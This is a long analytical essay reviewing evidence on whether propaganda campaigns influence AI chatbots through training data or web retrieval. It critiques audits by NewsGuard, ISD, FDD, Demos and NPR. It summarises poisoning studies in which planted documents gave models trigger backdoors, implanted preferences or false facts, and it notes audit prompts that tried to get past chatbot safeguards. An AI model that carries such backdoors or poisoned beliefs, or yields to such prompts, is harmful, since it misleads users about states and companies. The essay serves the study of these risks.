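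Llama did not reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site in a long-running Russian operation known as Doppelgänger. DFRLab concludes that an archived page does not necessarily reach a model, and that Doppelgänger has made little progress. The second conclusion goes too far, because language models memorise only a small part of their training data, mostly passages that recur. Llama could have been trained on ten thousand pages that each appeared once without a completion test detecting any of them.

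Glassbridge's domains also host paid press releases, which don't depend on JavaScript. Llama reproduced one of these almost word for word. In it, the Chinese state channel CGTN announced a documentary on the twentieth anniversary of the Iraq War. The release also appeared on PR Newswire, a large distribution service, so Llama may have learned it there. Either way, Meta's filters let some promotional text through. Llama also supplied the phone numbers of PR firms linked to the network.

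The test isn't useful for studying the Pravda network. Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, when the network's English-language site was new. Eleven months later, Common Crawl still held only 37 of the site's pages. If Llama failed to complete a Pravda article, the most likely reason would be that the article was published after the training data ended. A fair test would need a large base model trained on text from 2025 or later, and DFRLab notes that developers rarely release base models of that size.

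DFRLab writes that training data "has already been compromised" and predicts that the concentration of Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew" future answers. Its evidence supports the first claim for RT's article, but for Pravda it shows only that the pages are in an archive.

The Guardian is similarly quick to conclude that Parscale's sites have "already made that journey" into the training pipeline. The July index means the sites could reach future models, but training takes too long for that index to explain why some chatbots were citing them that same month. Live search is a much simpler explanation, although earlier crawls may also have included the sites.

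Nick Cleveland-Stout, who has investigated the Hanover Institute for the Quincy Institute, told the Guardian that training was the more worrying route because its effects are harder to check. There is much less evidence that campaigns have succeeded through training than through search.

### What 250 documents did

Accounts of AI poisoning often cite a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. DFRLab summarises it as showing that 250 malicious documents can "compromise the answers" of very large models. The study didn't test whether 250 articles about a country would change what a model says about it, though DFRLab's summary could lead readers to think they would.

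In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) taught models to produce gibberish when they encountered a particular string of text, called a trigger. Each planted document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens (words or parts of words). They scattered these documents through the training data and trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

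The researchers then compared what each model wrote with and without the trigger, using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly garbled. With 250 planted documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet needed no more planted documents. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest models' training data.

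The finding means that an attacker doesn't need to control a fixed percentage of a growing training set. But teaching a model to write nonsense after a secret phrase doesn't change how it describes a state, company or public figure. Ordinary users would never type the phrase, so they would see no difference. A campaign for the clothing manufacturer needs to change the model's answer to a question that buyers ask.

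Another reason to doubt that 250 documents would change an opinion is that they may have to compete with existing coverage. The trigger almost never appears in ordinary text, so almost nothing else in the training data affects how the model continues after it. But the manufacturer's name may already appear in hundreds of news stories about forced labour. The number of documents needed to outweigh those stories would presumably grow with the amount of coverage, and 250 might be enough for an obscure company with none.

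Souly and colleagues also tested a less destructive effect, making a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of planted examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. DFRLab's statement that only a full retraining can remove harmful content is therefore too strong, at least for this kind of attack. The researchers did not test whether either effect would survive the tuning that a commercial chatbot goes through.

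### Implanting a preference

An earlier experiment came much closer to what campaigners want. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tried to make models prefer one product to another, or believe a false comparison, without any trigger. They chose 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts and wrote 50 questions about each pair. For each pair, they put 40 questions into invented conversations in which an assistant always favoured the same side, such as HP printers over Epson ones, and kept the other 10 for testing.

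The planted conversations made up 0.1% of a training set of 100 billion tokens. The preferences they implanted were still measurable after the researchers tuned the trained models in two standard ways, first on examples of good answers and then on pairs of better and worse ones. When asked whether Texas was larger than California, one model with 7 billion parameters answered that Texas was slightly smaller and gave false areas for both states.

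This shows that text in the original training data can change what a tuned assistant tells anyone who asks. Supplying enough text would be much harder in a real campaign. The planted conversations came to 100 million tokens, over a hundred times the Hanover Institute's entire output of 560,000 words. A 0.1% share of the English FineWeb set, which has 15 trillion tokens, would be 15 billion tokens. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that 0.001% could be enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger, but that is an easier task.

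The test also made success fairly easy. The planted text consisted of questions and answers similar to those in the test, and the model only had to give the favoured statement a higher probability than its opposite. An article on a front site would have to influence answers to questions its writer hadn't seen.

Developers also update existing models with new text, which can introduce false claims. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, gave small Qwen2.5 models further training on text about 52 subjects, varying how much of it was false. When 10% was false, the models gave the false answer in 5% to 9% of cases. At 50% the rate was 27% to 33%, and at 90% or more it exceeded 55%. (The paper's abstract gives the 55% figure for the whole range from 50% upwards, which doesn't match its results.) The errors could be very basic, such as one model answering after the training that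 hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck.

These results suggest that accurate text protects a model considerably as long as there is more of it than false text. Being widely known seems to protect a fact less, since concrete, frequently mentioned facts shifted more than specialised ones. This is a little surprising, because the original training would have repeated those facts most. However, the further training contained only text about the tested subjects. In a real update, a campaign's pages would be a small part of a huge and varied collection, so the effect might be far weaker.

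### State media in training data

The best evidence that real propaganda changes a model's assessment comes from a study of text written for people. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced Chinese state media from a public training set to the answers of commercial chatbots. They started with about 530,000 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Chinese leader Xi Jinping.

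They compared these articles with the Chinese part of CulturaX, a filtered training set drawn from Common Crawl, by counting the five-word sequences that two documents share. They counted two documents as a match if their similarity was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means sharing 100 sequences if each document contains 500 different ones. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese collection. The rate ranged from 3.3% to 24% for documents mentioning particular leaders and political institutions.

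Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. The rest came from other sites, where people had reused the official wording. A developer who excluded all the known government and news sites would still train on most of this text.

The researchers tested commercial models on 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and checked whether its continuation nearly matched the rest. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the general Chinese web. Solomon Messing, a co-author, later repeated the test on newer models and found much higher rates.

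Memorised phrases don't show that the articles affected how favourably the models describe China's government, so Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, an older Meta model with 13 billion parameters, on different kinds of Chinese text. GPT-4o rated the answers about China's government from a version trained on 6,400 scripted articles as more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on other state-controlled news or random Chinese web pages also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

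That experiment supports the claim that the text itself caused the effect, but under unusual conditions. Llama 2 had been trained on very little Chinese, and the scripted articles came near the end of its training, when new text tends to have more influence. In a commercial model's training data, they would be mixed with a great deal of other Chinese writing.

Waight and colleagues then looked for signs of the same effect in commercial models by asking political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers, which were translated into the same language so that the assistants couldn't tell which language each question had been asked in. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions on other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, about what guessing would produce. The result was similar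 when GPT-4o judged answers to questions from real users.

The gap between languages could have other causes. Chinese writers may describe their country more warmly without any official script, and censorship removes criticism from the web even where the state publishes nothing in its place. The researchers acknowledge that each of their studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of media best explains the results as a whole. That control includes censorship, whereas a PR firm can publish articles but can't remove its opponents' articles from a national web.

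The pattern extends beyond China. The researchers chose 37 countries whose official language has at least 70% of its speakers living in that country, so that the country's media probably supply much of the text in that language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. With newer models and 38 countries, Messing reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and this difference, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. This correlation is unlikely to be noise, but countries with a free press differ from others in many ways besides their media.

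In small languages, a single state's outlets can supply a larger share of the available text. Li and colleagues found that state media supplied 17.8% of Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, and that state-controlled outlets published more than half of those. State media's share was 6.8% in Māori and 6.4% in Scottish Gaelic, two languages in which the Pravda network publishes, and all of it came from independent public broadcasters. Machine-translated Pravda articles would therefore compete with some reliable text in those languages, but not much.

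The same articles can also influence answers through retrieval. When Li and colleagues supplied four models with state-media articles on disputed territories, the answers shifted towards the claims of the country whose media had published the articles. Compared with answers given without the articles, the models' English answers agreed with Wikipedia less often in eight of the 16 set-ups and more often in only two. The models were from 2024 and the researchers chose which countries' articles to search, but the test shows that retrieved text can change answers on contested political questions as well as product lists.

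### What this implies for deliberate campaigns

The Chinese government scripted those newspaper articles for Chinese readers, and Waight and colleagues describe the influence on language models to date as "indirect and unintentional". RT's article and CGTN's press release were also aimed at people. For planted text, which is written mainly for AI systems, public evidence shows only that it is in Common Crawl. Parscale's sites are there, as are the Pravda network's, if they count as planted text. Nobody has published a test showing that a model memorised text from either.

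That gap exists partly because researchers have done little testing. A researcher could collect specific false claims that appear only on a campaign's sites, then ask models about them with search switched off. The test would compare models whose training data ended before the claims appeared with later models. If only the later models repeated the claims, the campaign's text would be the likely source. This test would miss a general shift in tone, but it wouldn't require access to training data.

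Research on state media gives some idea of which campaigns are most likely to succeed. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot of text, words its main ideas consistently, and uses a language that is scarce in training data and largely confined to one country. Parscale's sites have a few hundred archived entries in English, which already has an enormous amount of writing about Israel. The Pravda network publishes millions of articles that repeat the same claims, some in languages with very little other text. If planted text has already changed what a model learned about an actor, the change is more likely to appear in answers in those languages than in English answers about Gaza.

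## Audits of what public chatbots say

The search experiments and training tests each isolated one route by which planted text can reach an answer. In an audit, researchers ask unmodified public chatbots a fixed set of questions and classify the answers, usually without knowing whether a sentence came from training or from a web page.

Of the available evidence, audits come closest to showing what users see, but their headline rates range from 5% to 57%, mostly because they measure different things. The 5% figure is the share of answers that confirmed a false Kremlin claim. The 57% figure is how often chatbots cited outlets that one think tank classes as state-aligned, whether or not the answers were accurate.

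### Two audits of the Pravda network's claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published the best-known audit, *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, in March 2025. Its analysts chose 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread, such as the claim that the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's Truth Social app. They wrote three prompts for each claim. An "innocent" prompt asked about the claim neutrally, a "leading" one assumed it was true and asked for details, and a "malign" one was meant to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards.

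The analysts put 45 prompts to each of ten chatbots, eight of which cited sources. They coded an answer as misinformation if it repeated the false claim, either as fact or with only a caveat urging caution. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 18.22% gave no real answer and 48.22% debunked it. Fifty-six answers linked to Pravda articles.

The 33.55% combines all three kinds of prompt, so it doesn't measure how often someone asking in good faith would be misled. A chatbot that writes a false story on request has followed an instruction, which is a different failure. *Top 10 Generative AI Models Mimic Russian Disinformation Claims* (Sadeghi, 2024), an earlier NewsGuard audit, reported that eight of ten chatbots wrote full news articles about an invented whistleblower when a prompt told them to write for a local news site. But some failures in 2025 came from milder prompts. Six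 of the ten chatbots repeated the claim in the question when asked why Zelensky had banned Truth Social, and four did so when asked whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump.

NewsGuard didn't publish each chatbot's score, saying the problem was systemic. Alongside the audit, it launched a service to protect language models from foreign influence operations, so it had a commercial interest in the result. That doesn't make the result wrong, but it makes publishing the full list of prompts more important, and NewsGuard didn't do that either.

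*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, by Maxim Alyukov and three colleagues at the universities of Manchester and Bern, found much less repetition. On 22 April 2025, they put 13 English questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Five questions came from NewsGuard's audit, three concerned famous Kremlin claims that news outlets had widely debunked, and five concerned details found only in Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. In each prompt, they asked for a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources with links.

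The researchers asked each chatbot every question eight times, four times from Manchester and four from Bern, and let it decide whether to search the web. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) confirmed the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to support the claim.

This test differed from NewsGuard's in its questions, coding and timing. All 13 questions were neutral, whereas two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts were leading or malign. The coding was also more lenient. Ten answers presented Pravda pages as among "conflicting reports". Alyukov and colleagues coded these answers as not supporting the claim, but NewsGuard might have coded some of them as misinformation with a caveat. Developers had also had more than a month to correct answers that NewsGuard had publicised.

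Some of the researchers' criticisms of NewsGuard also go too far. They are right about the missing prompts, but they write that NewsGuard offered no coding scheme and treated repeating a claim the same as flagging it as disinformation. NewsGuard defined its three ratings and counted an answer as a debunk if it classed the claim as misinformation.

The audit collected 416 answers, but its effective sample is smaller because the answers came from 52 pairings of a question with a chatbot, and most chatbots answered a repeated question almost the same way each time. All 34 citations of the Pravda network came from five of those pairings. Copilot cited the network in every answer to three of the questions, while ChatGPT and Gemini never cited it.

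### Grooming or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids. Pravda sites appeared as sources in 20 of the 160 answers about details found only in Pravda stories, but in none of the 96 answers about famous claims. They argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of questions.

That pattern is good evidence about where Pravda pages surface but weaker evidence against grooming, because a campaign that floods the web would also succeed first where it has the least competition. The search tool picked a page because of a data void, but the page may have been there because of a campaign. The researchers answer that Pravda republishes pro-Kremlin material regardless of what Western media cover, so it doesn't seem to be aiming at voids. But a network that publishes thousands of articles a day will fill many voids even if it doesn't target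 them. Lawfare treats the two explanations as compatible, attributing some false answers to stories that happen to appear in search results and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems.

The audit also can't show whether grooming works through training. Alyukov and colleagues define grooming mainly as getting disinformation into training data, but a citation is evidence that a chatbot retrieved a page while answering. Gemini confirmed false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers, without ever citing a Pravda page. It may have accepted the question's premise, learned the claim in training, made up an answer or retrieved a page that it did not cite.

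Later evidence supports the part of the argument about scarce sources. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate answers more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are sparse. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes that finding and another, by Wack and other researchers, that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. If so, publishing accurate text on poorly covered topics would help both by adding reliable sources and by improving the training data.

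### Counting citations of Russian sources

Many audits count which sources a chatbot cites, because it is easier to classify a citation than to judge whether an answer is true. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes a test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation. ISD wrote a neutral, a biased and a "malicious" question on each of five topics related to the war in Ukraine. The malicious ones demanded material to support a fixed opinion, such as a list of war crimes committed by Ukrainians. The analysts put all 15 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, using new accounts and connections that appeared to come from countries where people speak each language. They published the results in October 2025.

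The researchers checked each of the 300 answers for sources attributable to the Russian state, including official channels, outlets the state controls (such as RT) and sites with hidden links to it. About 18% of the answers cited at least one, and the language of the question made little difference. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones.

Only two links in ISD's test led to the Pravda network. This fits the data-void explanation, because ISD asked about broad subjects such as peace talks, on which many reliable outlets have published. Ridl, a website about Russian affairs, takes the results as confirming the Manchester and Bern team's conclusion, but ISD wrote only that differences between topics could reflect data voids. The low count is also weak evidence of how successful the network is elsewhere. DFRLab found in March 2025 that ChatGPT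 and Gemini used Pravda content without disclosing its links to Russia, but it gave examples without reporting how often this happened.

A chatbot can reasonably cite a Russian government statement when someone asks about the main obstacles to peace in Ukraine, because that person needs to know Russia's position. ISD's count doesn't separate answers that quote the foreign ministry as one party to the war from answers that accept its claims. Disguised sources are a more serious problem. When ISD asked in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, ChatGPT cited verified sources but also an RT article reposted on an Azerbaijani website. Readers who distrust RT might not have realised that the article came from it.

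### EU sanctions on cited outlets

Many of the Russian outlets in ISD's results were under EU sanctions. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU asked Google to restrict sanctioned outlets in its search results, but it is less clear how the sanctions apply to chatbots that cite or paraphrase these outlets. ISD has asked the European Commission to clarify this.

A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, places extra duties on very large search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ISD reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT was close to that threshold. Companies above it have to answer more questions from regulators about the risks their services create, but crossing the threshold would not by itself settle how the sanctions apply.

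Blocking RT's own website would not have stopped ChatGPT from citing the RT article on the Azerbaijani site. ISD recommends that chatbot companies exclude Russian state-attributed sources or label them clearly. ISD's *Popular chatbots are citing Russian state propaganda* reproduces Maristany de las Casas's remarks to WIRED that removal is not the only issue and that users need context, including why the EU sanctioned a source. Labels seem better for questions about Russia's own position, because users can't judge that position if the chatbot hides every Russian statement of it.

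### Which state-funded outlets count as propaganda

The highest rate in any of these audits depends largely on one classification. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (Siskind, 2026) reports a test by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. Between 1 October and 12 November 2025, FDD researchers asked ChatGPT 5.0, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 about the war in Gaza, the war in Ukraine and the tensions between China and Taiwan. They wrote 20 questions on each topic, each in one neutral and two biased versions, for a total of about 180 prompts. Every prompt ended with "Cite your sources."

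FDD's regional experts then judged by hand whether each cited outlet was state-aligned, meaning it follows a government's agenda and lacks editorial independence. By this test, 57% of responses cited state-aligned media. Qatar-based Al Jazeera appeared 52% of the time. Without it the total would probably be much lower, but the published figures don't show by how much, because many of the answers that cited Al Jazeera may also have cited other state-aligned outlets.

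The percentages may also overstate how often individual answers cite an outlet. If all three models received all 180 prompts, they gave about 540 answers. 52% of those would be about 280, but Siskind counts only 228 citations of Al Jazeera. The percentages may instead be shares of questions for which at least one of the three models cited the outlet.

Siskind includes Al Jazeera because the Qatari government provides most of its money, members of the ruling family run it, and the campaign group Freedom House rates Qatar's media environment as "Not Free". She excludes the BBC, which also depends on public funding, because it keeps its editorial freedom. That distinction is reasonable, but it requires judgement about each outlet. Li and colleagues counted the BBC as state media, though as an independent broadcaster. NPR matched cited sites against several existing databases instead of relying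 on its own judgement.

FDD's rate would make more sense if it accounted for whether an outlet's owner has a stake in the subject. Chatbots cited Al Jazeera in answers to 70% of the neutral questions about Gaza, where its owner, Qatar, was a mediator, and 30% of those about Taiwan, where Qatar's interests are much less obvious. An outlet may be unreliable about its owner's affairs but reliable on a dispute elsewhere. Because the rate uses a single label for each outlet, it treats both kinds of citation as equally bad.

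A source's alignment with a state also doesn't show that a given article is wrong. When FDD asked which areas of Gaza Israel controlled, ChatGPT answered that more than 50% of the territory was under some form of Israeli control. It linked to an Al Jazeera article that put 70% in "no-go zones" and to a Palestinian site that gave 81%. Siskind treats the gap as a sign that citations lead readers to more extreme material. But the figures measure different things, since the 81% also includes land under displacement orders, which troops don't necessarily control. The clearer problem is that ChatGPT linked to sources that don't support its number.

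Siskind attributes Al Jazeera's prominence to successful GEO. A simpler explanation, based on her own description, is that the outlet has two decades of articles in several languages, has no paywall and allows search crawlers. Journalists wrote those articles for people, so most of the 57% is not evidence about planted text.

Pravda and TASS, the Russian state news agency, appeared in responses to 20% of FDD's neutral questions about Ukraine. When FDD asked for the latest casualty figures in the war, Claude cited Pravda, which did not appear in the first 100 Google results for the same prompt. A data void does not easily explain this, because many outlets report casualties. However, Siskind says that Claude searches with Brave instead of Google. The word "latest" may also favour a network that publishes all day.

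### Demos and a sanctioned front organisation

*GEO for Geopolitics*, a 2026 report by Miller, Perry and Devine for the British think tank Demos, tested claims from a single Russian front, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights organisation. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021, and the EU and the United States have sanctioned it. The researchers took 50 claims from ten of its articles, including the claim that Ukraine was using dead soldiers' bodies in meat products. They wrote prompts in English, French and German for models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral. According to Miller's *AI Manipulation* (2026), the test produced 3,000 answers, an average of four for each combination of claim, language and model.

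Nilsson-Julien reports in the Euronews article *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 16.6% of answers could serve the propaganda's purpose, because they endorsed a claim, repeated it uncritically or treated the foundation's reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without disclosing that the source was under sanctions. About 52% rejected or debunked the claim in some way.

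The 30.9% counts answers that did not disclose the sanctions, which an answer can omit without endorsing anything false. The 16.6% includes both answers that endorsed a bad source's claims and answers that treated the source as one side of a debate, though treating claims this lurid as open questions is also a serious error. Adding the two groups therefore does not show that almost half the answers spread propaganda.

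OpenAI objected that Demos had tested GPT-4.1 Mini, which OpenAI had since retired and had offered only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral likewise distinguished the raw model in the test from its finished product, which has its own reasoning and context scanning. These objections limit what the audit shows about public chatbots, but it is still relevant because other companies build their own services on models of this kind. Demos also tested the same version of Gemini that Alyukov and colleagues had tested more than a year earlier.

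Miller attributes the results to retrieval, arguing that the operation had set up its pages for machines. He reports that 98% of the audited pages allowed AI crawlers to extract unlimited text. A hostile personal blog, flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, replies that a common WordPress plugin adds this setting by default and that Demos' own page about the report has it too. If that is right, the setting is poor evidence of intent. flyingpenguin also points out that the researchers did not check whether the models had learned the claims in training. Asking the same questions with web search off would have helped to distinguish the effects of training from those of retrieval.

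In the 2024 audit, Sadeghi described a chatbot that relied on the foundation's "months-long investigation" into an invented forced-fertilisation programme in Ukraine. Two years later, even though the foundation had been exposed and sanctioned, Mistral's model cited another of its supposed months-long investigations, this time into Zelensky's alleged cryptocurrency business.

### The NPR test of July 2026

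In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots on 15 false claims that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each claim, they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the claim was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NewsGuard asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude all 30 questions in English, with web access on.

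NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the false claim at the start, accurately analysed the claim or its sources at some point, and reached the right conclusion. It coded answers that did none of these as complete failures and answers that did only some as "muddled". On average, the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time.

That looks like a large improvement on the 48% in NewsGuard's 2025 audit. Part of the improvement may be real, but the 2026 test had no malign prompts, used different claims and left out several of the earlier chatbots. The "muddled" category also included answers that might have passed another audit. For example, Meta AI accepted a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, then warned in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation. Wack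 told NPR that a late caveat is better than none, but doubted that it excuses the rest of the answer.

NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search, which most audits don't do. A search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. This standard favors the search engines, since a user may click the wrong link, but the chatbots still failed less often. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links did. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the ones they addressed.

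Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. The same objection applies to almost every audit here, since they measure what happens once someone asks about a false claim, not how often anyone asks. The results can also go out of date quickly. After NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them, so anyone repeating the audit would need new questions.

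### How design choices change the rate

Each row of the table takes one audit and changes a single choice in its questioning, counting or reporting. Percentages missing from the audits were calculated from their published counts.

| Choice | Audit | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or loaded questions | ISD, 2025 | 11% of answers to neutral questions cited Russian state sources | 24% of answers to malicious questions did |
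| Famous or obscure claims | Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 0% of answers on famous claims cited Pravda | 12.5% of answers on details found only in Pravda stories did |
| Separate or pooled chatbots | Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | Copilot cited Pravda in 27% of its answers, ChatGPT in none | The four chatbots together did so in 8% |
| "Endorses" or "cites" | Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 1% of answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim | 8% cited Pravda for any reason |
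| Excluding or including repeats with a caveat | NewsGuard, 2024 | 27% of answers repeated the claim outright | 32% repeated it with or without a caveat |
| Including or excluding non-answers | NewsGuard, 2025 | 34% of all answers repeated the claim | 41% of those that gave a real answer did |

The choice between "cites" and "endorses" makes the largest proportional difference wherever both rates are above zero. From the same answers, someone can truthfully report an 8% citation rate to show that Pravda is reaching chatbots, or a 1% endorsement rate to show that chatbots resist it. The citation rate is better for judging whether a planted page reached the answer, and the endorsement rate is better for judging whether the page misled anyone who read only the answer.

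Pooling results across chatbots matters most to users. The pooled figure, 8% of answers citing Pravda, is far below Copilot's rate on these questions and above ChatGPT's. NewsGuard did not name the systems it tested in 2025, so it left out the information that would have helped readers most.

Results can also vary by model version, so "ChatGPT" is not a precise enough name for an audit. In a small side test from the United Kingdom, 6% of ChatGPT-4o's answers supported a false claim, while the smaller ChatGPT-4o-mini gave no such answers. Alyukov and colleagues did not run this comparison systematically, so it doesn't show that small models are safer.

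### Publishers that block AI crawlers

Siskind argues that state media benefit when other publishers' content is unavailable to AI systems. She cites a survey by the PR firm BuzzStream in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their content, not just from training on it.

Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026), in *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, tested the idea with monthly data on 8,082 news and media sites from 2022 to 2025. They combined estimates of each site's visits from five AI platforms with archived records of which crawlers it blocked. They measured reliability with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which scores factual reporting from 0 (best) to 10 (worst).

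Reliable outlets were more likely to block AI platforms. Sites with high factual ratings made up about 55% of the sample but 85% to 97% of the sites blocking each platform. Low-quality publishers almost never blocked them. Blocking therefore lowered the average quality of the sites still open to ChatGPT and Perplexity.

The sites people reached through AI platforms in 2025, however, were more factual than those they reached through ordinary search. They scored between 1.68 and 2.18 on average, compared with 2.50 for search (lower scores are more factual). Zhou and colleagues also found that publishers that blocked Perplexity lost 46% to 48% of their visits from it. Most of the displaced traffic went to other large outlets, and traffic from reliable outlets tended to go to other reliable ones. The sites people visited through Perplexity became only modestly less factual on average, although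 the pool of sites available to it had deteriorated more.

This is moderately reassuring about news sites in general, but less so about planted text. The researchers measured visits, and many people read an AI answer without clicking on its links. They also studied only outlets with a rating, so a front site that opened last month would probably be missing. Such a site does best on obscure questions, which a large average can hide. If the only newspaper that investigated the clothing manufacturer blocks a chatbot's crawler, access to other good newspapers doesn't help the chatbot much.

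Blocking also can't explain every citation of state media. By December 2025, only 484 of the sites had ever blocked Claude's crawlers, compared with 2,613 for ChatGPT's, yet Claude was the chatbot that cited Pravda on casualty figures. FDD could test this by publishing separate rates for each model. If blocking is the main cause, the most heavily blocked platforms should cite the most state media, other things being equal.

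### Claims about events and descriptions of actors

Almost all of these audits check claims about whether something happened. This works for false stories about Zelensky's villas, but it misses much of what campaigns try to achieve. A chatbot that repeated the Hanover Institute's point about the lack of verdicts on war crimes in Gaza, and omitted the arrest warrants, could give a misleading description of Israel without making a false statement, so NewsGuard's and NPR's coding would not catch it.

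Some tests come closer to measuring how chatbots describe states, companies and public figures. Waight and colleagues asked raters only which of two answers about China's government was more favourable, so the researchers didn't need to decide what the correct description would be. NPR asked about candidates' priorities in 2026 House races, but it counted citations rather than judging the descriptions.

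The third is Demos' *Electoral Hallucinations* (2026), which tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI summaries, Grok and the companion chatbot Replika on a single day before Scotland's 2026 election. Robinson's *The Next Information War Is Already Here* reports that about a third of the questions produced misinformation, including fake scandals and invented candidates. This suggests that chatbots may make false statements about politicians without any campaign's influence, although the audit didn't test planted text. An auditor who finds a false scandal in an answer therefore can't assume that an opponent planted it.

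An audit of the clothing manufacturer would need different coding. Auditors could ask chatbots what the company is known for, how it treats workers and whether its reforms are real. Coders could record which criticisms appear in each answer, whether the answer attributes the company's claims to the company, and what it concludes. Auditors would also need to ask about similar manufacturers that had bought no publicity, because chatbots might describe the whole industry mildly.

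### Why an audit can't show what caused an answer

If the manufacturer's audit finds a chatbot calling the company reformed and citing the invented "institute for ethical sourcing", the institute may not have caused the answer. The chatbot might have given the same answer from the company's own press release if the institute had never existed. It might also have learned the claim in training and searched for a page to support it, or accepted the wording of the question. The audit records the answer and its links, which are consistent with all these explanations.

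It is especially hard to tell whether the Pravda network changes a chatbot's answers, because if the network's pages vanished, the chatbot might find the same false claim on RT's website or in a repost elsewhere. A chatbot could therefore link to the network without the network having changed the answer.

NPR found that Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones. Those sources may have misled Claude, but the same pattern would appear if little reliable text existed about the claims it failed on, because Claude would find more state media and less evidence to debunk them.

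An audit could supply the missing comparison if it started before the campaign. Someone who had asked several chatbots the same questions about Gaza every day from July 2026 could have compared the answers before and after the Hanover Institute opened on 6 August. Answers to questions about another conflict, on which the institute published nothing, would have shown how much the chatbots' answers were changing anyway.

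## Estimates of how many people see planted claims, and whether opinions move

Audits can't show how many people see the answers they collect, because researchers choose the questions. *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, a 2026 post by the American Sunlight Project, estimates that chatbots in the EU give at least 500,000 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine a month. The true number could be several times higher, but few of those answers would contain text planted for AI systems. Experiments suggest that reading an AI answer can shift opinions modestly, although the most relevant ones did not test planted text about a state, company or public figure.

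### How the estimate works

The estimate multiplies five numbers for each country and then adds up the countries:

affected answers a month = population × share of people who use chatbots for news × share of their visits that concern Ukraine × prompts per visit × share of answers that are Russian-influenced

The total is 504,060, of which Germany accounts for 126,710.

The share of people who use chatbots for news comes from *Digital News Report 2025*, by Newman, Ross Arguedas and colleagues, an online survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. The survey measured weekly use, which averaged 7% across all markets, but the American Sunlight Project counted each user as making one visit a month. If each weekly user makes at least one visit a week, there are at least 4.3 times as many visits as the estimate assumes. In its post, the Project acknowledges that people probably visit more than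 once a month, but it doesn't mention that the survey asked about weekly use.

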